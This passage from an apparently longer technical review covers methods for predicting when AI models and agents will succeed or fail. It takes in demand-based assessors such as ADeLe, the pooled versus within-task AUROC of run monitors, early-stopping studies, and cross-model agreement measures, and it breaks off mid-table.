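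Two models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, and forcing a match can confound the comparison again. If a researcher removes easy questions from the stronger model's test until the accuracies agree, the two models no longer face the same mix of difficulty. Even when accuracies match, a difference in predictability scores could come from the models or from their assessors, since one model's failures may follow a pattern that its assessor is too crude to detect.

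Another option is to report accuracy and predictability separately, as Pacchiardi and colleagues do when they plot accuracy against AUROC for their pairs. They also suggest looking for the *Pareto front*, the pairs that no other pair beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. This avoids choosing how much accuracy is worth giving up for predictability. But AUROC still depends on the mix of questions, and each point on the plot describes a pair.

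The choice of the second measure matters too. Rabanser and colleagues plot reliability against accuracy for 15 models that power agents, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. A third of their reliability score is 1 minus the Brier score of the confidence that the agent states after finishing a task. An agent that always states its true average success rate gets 0.75 on this part if it succeeds half the time, and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. Some of the upward trend would therefore appear even if agents never learned to tell their successful runs from their failed ones.

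The separate components are more informative. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both of the paper's benchmarks. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. On GAIA it fell for some of the newest models, so better calibration there did not make failures easier to pick out.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look unpredictable. Earlier checks had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Almost every agent was more predictable on those 26 tasks than on the full set, mostly because its calibration was better. An agent that solves a task and is confident about it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Matching and base-rate adjustment can't correct this, because both rely on the recorded outcomes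 being correct.

### What stronger assessors might find

PredictaBoard's results give a lower limit on how predictable the 41 models are, because the assessors received only a numerical summary of the question's text, not the models' activations. Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained small language models as assessors, but these did no better than the simple classifiers. The team did not test large language models as assessors.

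*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared PredictaBoard-style assessors with probes that read the target model's activations before it begins to answer. The researchers trained both on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On unseen TriviaQA questions, the assessors had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85, well above PredictaBoard's 0.7, and beat the probes for five of the six models. One possible reason for the higher AUROCs is that models can guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided such questions because lucky guesses make it harder to tell what a model knows.

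The order changed on two kinds of unfamiliar question, where the probes did better than the assessors. When the models had to name the country a city is in, the assessors' AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.71 and the probes' were 0.73 to 0.88. On simple arithmetic, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 and the assessors 0.34 to 0.53. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.34 is worse than no assessor, because rejecting the questions it rates lowest tends to lower accuracy. Neither method got above 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Activations therefore contain information that text summaries lack, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

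An assessor that reads the text more thoroughly may recover part of that advantage. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compared how well a probe and BERT, a small language model given only the text, could forecast whether Llama 3.1 8B would solve mathematics problems. Before Llama had written any reasoning, the probe's forecasts were correct for 76% of olympiad problems and BERT's for 71%. On school problems the figures were 69% and 66%. Guessing would be right about half the time. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers chose which of Llama's layers it would read based on results on the test set.

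Other researchers have changed the inputs instead. Embeddings mainly capture what a question is about, and two questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty, so some newer assessors use ratings of what each question demands. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) forecasts whether coding agents will complete tasks from a benchmark left out of training. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and adds features of the task and the agent. Its AUROC covers many agents at once, so a predictor can also raise its score by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones.

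## ADeLe: predicting success from rated task demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) gives an assessor ratings of what each question requires, such as how much chemistry or logical reasoning, instead of the question's wording. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described the method in a March 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They reason that a demand means the same thing in every benchmark, so a pattern learned from law exams and chemistry problems may still hold on a test the assessor wasn't trained on.

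### Rating a question

ADeLe rates questions on 18 demands. Eleven are mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question or a similar one has appeared before, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. A written rubric for each demand describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three examples of each level.

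One of the paper's examples comes from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, and concerns a 58-year-old man. It received these ratings:

| Rating | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension; logical reasoning; atypicality |
| 2 | Attention; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; quantitative reasoning; knowledge of formal sciences; volume |
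| 1 | Verbal expression; knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Learning and abstraction; modelling other minds; spatial reasoning; everyday knowledge; knowledge of social sciences |

The rubrics explain most of these ratings. Levels 1 to 5 of the knowledge scales correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study, so the question is rated as needing graduate-level medicine. Verbal expression gets a 1 because the rubric assigns that level to tasks that need expertise but have a simple answer. Learning and abstraction gets a 0 because applying an established procedure doesn't count as learning, however complex the procedure is.

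A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and close to 100 for an open-ended one.

GPT-4o rated the questions, taking one rubric and one question at a time, reasoning step by step, and giving a whole number. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each demand, with three people rating each question. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 conventionally counts as good. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a consensus, with which GPT-4o's agreement averaged 0.86. The human raters' agreement shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently, but not that the levels are evenly spaced. Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to be one that about a tenth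 as many people could reach as the level below, but they used this as a rule of thumb and didn't measure it.

### From ratings to a forecast

The assessor is a random forest, trained separately for each target model on that model's past results. Each tree sorts questions by their ratings. One tree might separate questions with an applied-science rating above 3, split that group by volume, and continue until the medical question is in a small group with training questions that have similar ratings. The tree's forecast is the share of those training questions that the target model answered correctly, and the forest averages the forecasts from all its trees.

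To explain the forest's forecasts in terms of what the target model can do, Zhou and colleagues summarise each model in an *ability profile*, which has one number for each demand. To find Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural sciences, they kept the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating than natural sciences. They then calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is 4.3, the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The model should get about half of the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

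An ability is less sensitive to the choice of questions than an average score is. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If a tester included the 699 level-5 questions 500 times each, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Ability estimates are less certain for the strongest and weakest models. Some of the strongest models have estimated abilities above 5, although no question is rated that high. These estimates depend on the shape of the curve and on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. For the weakest models, which fail many easy questions, the curve may never reach 50%. The researchers therefore calculate ability as the area under the curve, which nearly equals the 50% point when the curve starts close to 100%.

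The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a formula for forecasting from an ability profile by hand:

$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^{r} + g^{r}\right)\right]^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's ability on demand $i$, $d_i$ is the question's rating on that demand, and $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly. The constant $r$ controls how much a single weak point lowers the forecast, and 0.25 worked best of the three values tested. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.3 on every demand and can't guess the answer to the medical question. The term $\sigma(a_i-d_i)$ is 0.33 for applied sciences, 0.57 for natural sciences, 0.79 for each demand rated 3, and above 0.9 for the rest. The forecast is 0.68, or 0.80 if the question had four answer options.

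A forecast of 0.68 looks too high, because a model with an ability of 4.3 should get fewer than half of such level-5 questions right. The formula lets the many easy demands make up for the one that is too hard. In the tests, the formula ranked questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error was 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the random forest.

### Results for 15 models

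The test used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 target models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues compared predictions based on the demand ratings with those of two assessors that use the question text. One was a random forest given GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, averaged over the words in the question. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three methods on new questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training.

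The table gives average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate target models. The first three rows come from the preprint and the others from the *Nature* supplement.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Same features as the first row, but rated by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
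| Six best of the 19 features | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| A single difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The main result hardly changed between versions. The *Nature* supplement gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the full set of features, against 0.839, 0.810 and 0.747 in the preprint. The ratings also led to better calibrated probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

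*ADeLe*, a summary on Microsoft's website, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. AUROC measures only how well the assessor ranks the questions, so this doesn't mean that 88% of its forecasts were right.

The fine-tuned model did just as well on familiar tasks, so the case for demand ratings depends on their advantage on unfamiliar questions. Part of that advantage comes from using GPT-4o as the rater, since it interprets text much better than an 8-billion-parameter model. When Llama 3.1 8B rated the demands instead, the demand-based assessor did worse than the fine-tuned version of the same model on new tasks (0.76 against 0.79) and only slightly better on new benchmarks (0.71 against 0.69).

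A much simpler method also came close. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and gave the assessor only that rating. This scored 0.70 on new benchmarks, 0.05 below the full set of features. The gap was larger on familiar tasks, at 0.11. Six features did nearly as well as all 19 on new benchmarks, although the researchers had picked those six using results from the same questions.

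The GloVe word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks, which may partly be a side effect of the test. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate on the remaining questions. An assessor that cannot use anything in the new questions and falls back on that average will therefore predict more success on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. GloVe dates from 2014, so its failure is weak evidence about newer embeddings.

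These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with PredictaBoard's best of about 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. ADeLe's questions range from school exams to olympiad mathematics, and a wide range of difficulty makes ranking easier.

Training the random forest took about four seconds on a laptop, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a GPU. But GPT-4o must give each new question 18 separate ratings before the assessor can make a forecast. If the target model is cheap to run, the forecast may cost more than the model's answer, so ADeLe is better suited to deciding whether a model is safe to use for some kind of work than to saving money on individual questions.

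### Which models were hardest to predict

GPT-4o was the best-predicted model in all three settings. Predictions for the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, worsened the most on new benchmarks.

| Target model | Accuracy | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
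| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the models being predicted, so its ratings might have reflected its own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rate the questions instead. GPT-4o was still the model whose success was predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks.

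The choice of questions is a more likely source of bias. The researchers looked for benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, which gave GPT-4o a good mix of successes and failures. They also removed about 12% of the questions because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This made the recorded results more reliable for GPT-4o but not for the other target models. The effect is probably small, since Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable as GPT-4o.

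Zhou and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' results mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeed even at level 5, so the assessor has few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues also point out that 20 benchmarks can't cover every combination of demands. The shortage of hard questions may explain o1's results, but it doesn't explain the 7B model's. The 7B model failed 44% of the questions, so the assessor had plenty of failures to learn from, yet its AUROC was still 0.11 lower on new benchmarks than on new tasks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less accurate and doesn't reason at length, the drop was only 0.02.

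Random sampling could also explain some of the drop, but not most of it. The researchers ran o1 at temperature 1, the distilled models at 0.6, and the others at 0. Randomness makes single answers harder to predict, but it should do so on familiar tasks too, and the assessor predicted o1's results well on those.

The assessor may instead have learned relationships that hold only within certain benchmarks. When it used only the six best features, its AUROC for o1 on new benchmarks rose from 0.71 to 0.74, which suggests some overfitting. A reasoning model's success could also depend on something the rubrics leave out, such as how closely a problem resembles those it was trained on, but nobody has tested that here.

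### Item response theory and shared assessors

ADeLe's idea of ability comes from *item response theory*, which educational testers use to compare people who have taken different tests. A common version of the theory gives the chance of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $k$ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With $k = 1$, a model of ability 1.5 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0.5. Researchers estimate all these values together from a table of which models solved which questions.

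This method can fill gaps in the table, for example by forecasting how a model would do on a question that only other models have tried. It can't make forecasts for a question that no model has tried, because estimating $b$ requires results. An older extension, the *linear logistic test model*, solves this by calculating difficulty as a weighted sum of the question's features. But it gives each test-taker just one ability, so it can't represent a model good at chemistry and bad at logic.

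The estimates also depend on which models are in the table. In a 2026 note promoting ADeLe, the ADeLe Team makes this objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to place many AI models on one scale. The scale can shift when stronger models and harder benchmarks are added. ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone, so adding other models doesn't change the estimates.

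That independence requires every new model to answer thousands of questions. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same ability profiles, but that is still a lot for a slow or costly system.

An assessor shared across models can work with far fewer answers from each new model. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo train one assessor on the results of many earlier models. A new model answers a small set of reference questions, and the assessor combines those results with the features of a further question to predict whether the new model will solve it. The reference results help because a new model that fails the same questions as an earlier one may fail other questions for the same reasons. But Zhou and colleagues list this assessor among those that do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question.

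Demand ratings could be combined with sharing results across models. Zhou and colleagues tried one version of this, training a single random forest for all 15 models on the 19 features and the name of the target model. It scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the separate forests. Sharing added little because each model already had about 16,000 results. The test also didn't measure prediction for new models, since a name the forest has never seen gives it no information. A more useful experiment would replace the name with the new model's results on about a hundred reference questions.

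### Newer models

All 15 target models are now old. The most capable, o1, dates from December 2024, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have come out since the preprint. Microsoft's summary mentions GPT-5 as another reasoning model that shows gains over standard ones, but doesn't report how well ADeLe predicts GPT-5's successes and failures.

The existing questions would be a poor test of today's best models. Since o1 already answered 84% of them correctly, a much stronger model would produce few failures for training an assessor. The rubrics also give the same top rating to a hard graduate-level problem and to one that would occupy specialists for years. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10, for questions that now get the top rating. Using it would require many more questions at those levels and a rater that can tell the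 levels apart.

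## Predicting whether an agent's run will fail

SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two of its tasks, both from the web framework Django, that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 0.1 chance of failing and every run of the second a 0.9 chance. Its AUROC over all twenty runs is 0.90, which is high, but it can't identify which attempt at django-10914 will fail, because it gives all ten the same forecast.

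The 0.90 comes from comparing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs. The predictor gets a point when the failed run has the higher forecast of failure, and half a point for a tie.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
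| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

*Pooled AUROC* compares runs from the whole test. *Within-task AUROC* compares only runs of the same task by the same model. If task $u$ has $n_u$ pairs of a failed and a successful run, and an AUROC of $A_u$, then

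$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u A_u}{\sum_u n_u}$$

Tasks that the model always solves or always fails have no such pairs and drop out. The pooled score is a weighted average of the within-task score and the score on all other pairs:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.99.

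The share $w$ shrinks as tasks are added, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. A test with 500 tasks, half like one of the Django tasks and half like the other, would have 4,500 same-task pairs out of 6.25 million, or 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost exactly this share in a real collection of 500 tasks with ten runs each, and smaller shares in their larger collections. More than 99.93% of the pairs therefore compare different tasks or different models. If a predictor went from useless to perfect on the same-task pairs and did no better on the rest, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

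Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that many studies run each task only once, which makes $w$ exactly zero. Bulut studied models that reason in writing before they answer. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the written reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873. A probe that used the model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning scored 0.849 over all problems but 0.496, about chance, among answers to the same problem. The 0.849 therefore doesn't show that a run's outcome is settled almost immediately.

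A high pooled score may still reflect real information about individual runs. A monitor that recognised failing runs would also do well on cross-task pairs, and a perfect one would score 1 on both cross-task and same-task pairs. But you can't tell from the pooled score alone whether it came from information about the runs or about the tasks.

### How monitors do within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected public records in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The largest set has 80,036 runs of a coding agent with three Llama 3 models. They built predictors from features of a run's first few turns, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions, and kept every task out of either the training or the test data. They also rebuilt Automata, a published monitor. These are results on the Llama runs:

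| Predictor | What it uses from the current run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the same task and model | Nothing | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and project name | Nothing | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Automata | First turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Run features | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Run features | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Run features | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

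The first row is what the study calls a difficulty oracle. For the pooled score, its forecast for each run leaves out that run's own result so that the result doesn't leak into the forecast. Doing the same for the within-task score would distort it. For example, django-10914 had one failed run and nine successful ones. The failed run would get a failure forecast of 0, because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful run would get 1/9. The failed run would then rank below all nine successes, for an AUROC of 0. The researchers therefore use the plain task average within a task, which makes every pair a tie.

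The last row covers only runs that were still going after twenty turns, and those may differ from the rest. To check whether this explained the rise, the researchers followed 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Among these runs, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so evidence of failure builds up during a run.

The predictive signal builds up less for stronger agents. In 67,074 runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much more capable coding model, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth. In a third set of runs, with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than capability, so the pattern is only a correlation.

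Pooled and within-task AUROC can differ widely for a working system such as *EarlyEval*. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed it to make benchmarks less expensive to run by ending a run once its outcome looks clear. They report that it removes 13% to 26% of agents' steps with 89% to 97% accuracy. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task AUROC could only be 0.5. After five steps, its within-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52. This matters little for estimating an agent's average score, which was Shi and colleagues' aim, but it makes EarlyEval a poor guide to which of two attempts at a task to stop.

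Activations did not do much better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two models after one, three, five and ten turns, using ten runs of the same 500 tasks for each model. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The probes could identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on. For one model, a baseline using three measures of run length beat the best probe on pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but it scored 0.50 within tasks. The experiment was large enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, so it could have missed a weaker signal, such as 0.53.

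Some published figures are too high because the monitor makes its forecast at a point such as 25% of the way through a run, which can't be identified until the run ends. Automata scored 0.630 at that point but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of text. Forecasts based only on the run's final length scored 0.614.

The current run also adds little to a prediction that already uses a record of earlier attempts. On the set with 17 models, a predictor that used only the model's other runs of the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding features of the entire current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 and left the Brier score unchanged to three decimals.

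### Evidence that early warnings work

Other teams have reported much better predictions from the start of a run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In TextCraft, a game in which the agent crafts items from recipes, the probes had AUROCs of up to 0.86 after the first round. A series of probes that could stop a run at any of the first six rounds cut the number of generated tokens by up to 60.2%, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish.

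The team tested the probes on tasks that weren't in their training data, so memorised tasks can't explain this result. But a probe could still have learned to recognise hard tasks, such as those with long recipes, which would raise the AUROCs because they are pooled across tasks. Some of the signal may well be specific to the run, since small models' failures are the easiest to predict within a task. The probes save tokens in either case, but if the savings come mostly from hard tasks, an operator could save even more by not starting those runs.

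Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, present a stronger case. Their monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the coding agent's last eight steps. It was trained partly by comparing a successful and a failed run of the same task at a similar stage, which rewarded it for finding differences between runs. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a threshold meant to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens used by four models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule that counted only steps saved 11.4%.

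The monitor caught 30.5% of that model's failures at this threshold. It still caught 22.8% when Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from its input, so much of its performance did not depend on those steps. Wang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC.

They also tried restarting the runs that the monitor stopped, with a looser threshold that stops up to 25% of good runs. Their percentages imply these numbers for 500 test runs of Qwen3.6-27B:

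| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Net change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 114 | 80 | |
| Restarted from scratch | 23 rescued | 22 lost | +1 |
| Restarted with the earlier edits available | 33 rescued | 7 lost | +26 |

Restarting from scratch barely changed the success rate, which went from 66.6% to 66.8%. Making the stopped run's edits available raised it to 71.8% but increased total token use by 43.8%. Runs restarted from scratch shared only the task with the runs they replaced, yet they succeeded in 58 of the 80 cases where the original would have succeeded and in only 23 of the 114 where it would have failed. Success depended largely on the task, which limits how much stopping a run and trying again can help.

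How early a run's failure can be predicted may depend on the kind of work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure computed from token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run, so early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped.

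Agents changed direction less often in command-line tasks, where an early mistake can leave a damaged file behind. Their stated confidence halfway through these tasks had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. These scores are also pooled, so hard tasks may account for part of them. For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This gave more correct answers than intervening during the run, for a similar number of steps.

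Pooled scores understate how hard it is to judge even finished runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 660 customer-service runs. Transcript length alone separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.640, while the distance between the agent's activations and those in known successful runs reached 0.787. Length worked only for airline tasks (0.740), because failed runs in retail tasks were slightly shorter (0.456). The activation measure fell to 0.624 for failures in which no tool had reported an error.

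### Forecasts made before the run

Predicting which tasks an agent will fail is easier, and it can be done before the agent starts. *Agent psychometrics* uses item response theory to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty from leaderboard results. The researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from a list of task features $f$:

$$\hat\beta = w^{\top} f + b$$

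Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and $b$ is a constant. Some features are embeddings, and 15 are a language model's ratings of properties such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. This model gets the problem statement, the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution. The predicted difficulty and an agent's ability together give a forecast for a task that no agent has attempted.

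| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Task features | Difficulty estimated from actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

These are AUROCs for tasks left out of training, except in the last column, which gives a ceiling for this kind of model. With ratings based only on the problem statement, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786. This figure is more relevant to someone with a new bug to fix, who has no reference solution to show the rater. Forecasts also got worse when the researchers left a whole benchmark out of training: the best AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO.

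The first column is high even for forecasts that use no information about the task, because the pairs include runs by both strong and weak agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows this using results from 497 agent configurations on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

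Krsteski and Meyer therefore standardise task difficulties within each benchmark and measure how well a predictor orders the tasks by difficulty. They use a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reasons in writing about the task description, and five small models then process this text. The predictor's inputs include the small models' token entropy at each position, the disagreements between them and an embedding of the reasoning. The correlation was 0.399 when training included other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.225 for a benchmark left out of training entirely. The length of the description alone gave 0.086 and 0.101 in the same two settings.

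By this stricter measure, forecasts of difficulty are useful but rough. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that forecasting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for running each task ten times.

A wrong forecast can reveal a faulty task. The predictor rated the task django-14725 as about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's prompt left out information the agent needed. Finding faulty tasks this way requires running the agents first.

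### Which decisions need which forecast

A forecast about the task is enough for decisions made before the run, such as whether to use an agent, which model to choose and how many tokens to set aside. Benchmark designers can also use one to pick tasks of suitable difficulty. Whether to stop, restart or call in a person during a run depends on how that attempt is going, so the operator needs a forecast with good within-task AUROC.

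Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks an agent solved. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 of 500 tasks when it attempted them in rotation. It solved 162 when the software chose the tasks with the best estimated chance of success per token, starting from another model's results and updating the estimates as it went. It solved 173 when the software used the true success rates. The comparison somewhat overstates this method's advantage, because the software was given each task's average token use in advance. Other models' results can also be misleading. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, the agent solved 46 tasks when the software started from those results and 53 when it started with no information.

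Stopping runs early did not help. In runs of the other model, Laguna-XS.2, adding Automata's forecast after five turns to the choice of tasks reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though none of these differences was statistically clear. In simulations of monitors of different quality, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors tested on actual runs scored 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

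The two Django tasks help explain why a monitor has to be so accurate to be useful. A monitor that catches half of all failures and wrongly stops 10% of successes has an AUROC of about 0.82, if its scores for failures and for successes follow bell curves of equal width. In 100 runs of django-10914, it would stop 5 failures and 9 successes. In 100 runs of django-10973, it would stop 45 failures and 1 success. Its alarms are reliable only on django-10973, which a sensible operator with a limited budget would have skipped. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 and the same false alarm rate would catch only about 13% of failures.

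These thresholds apply to an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible with a given number of tokens. If an agent can delete a customer's data, a failed run may do far more harm than wasting tokens. A less accurate monitor could then be worth having, especially if an alarm only pauses the run until a person has looked at it.

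## Predicting one model with another

*Cross-prediction* means using a second model to predict what a target model will do. The simplest method is to give the second model the same question and take its answer as the forecast. A user who has records of the target's behaviour can instead include some as examples in the second model's prompt or, with thousands of records, *fine-tune* the second model, which means training it further on them. In *self-prediction*, the target model forecasts its own behaviour.

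### Agreement between two models

The agreement rate between two models is the share of questions to which they give the same answer, which is also how often one model's answer correctly predicts the other's. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and if they choose among the three wrong options at random, they pick the same one a third of the time. They therefore agree on about 81.3% of the questions because both are usually right.

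The target answers correctly 90% of the time, so an answer key would predict its answers 90% of the time, which is better than the second model does. The second model is still useful when no key is available, but it can outperform a key only by making some of the same mistakes as the target.

*Error consistency*, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues designed for comparing image classifiers with people, removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give it as

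$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. The table shows three pairs of models on 100 questions.

| Pair | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed | Expected | Error consistency |
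|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
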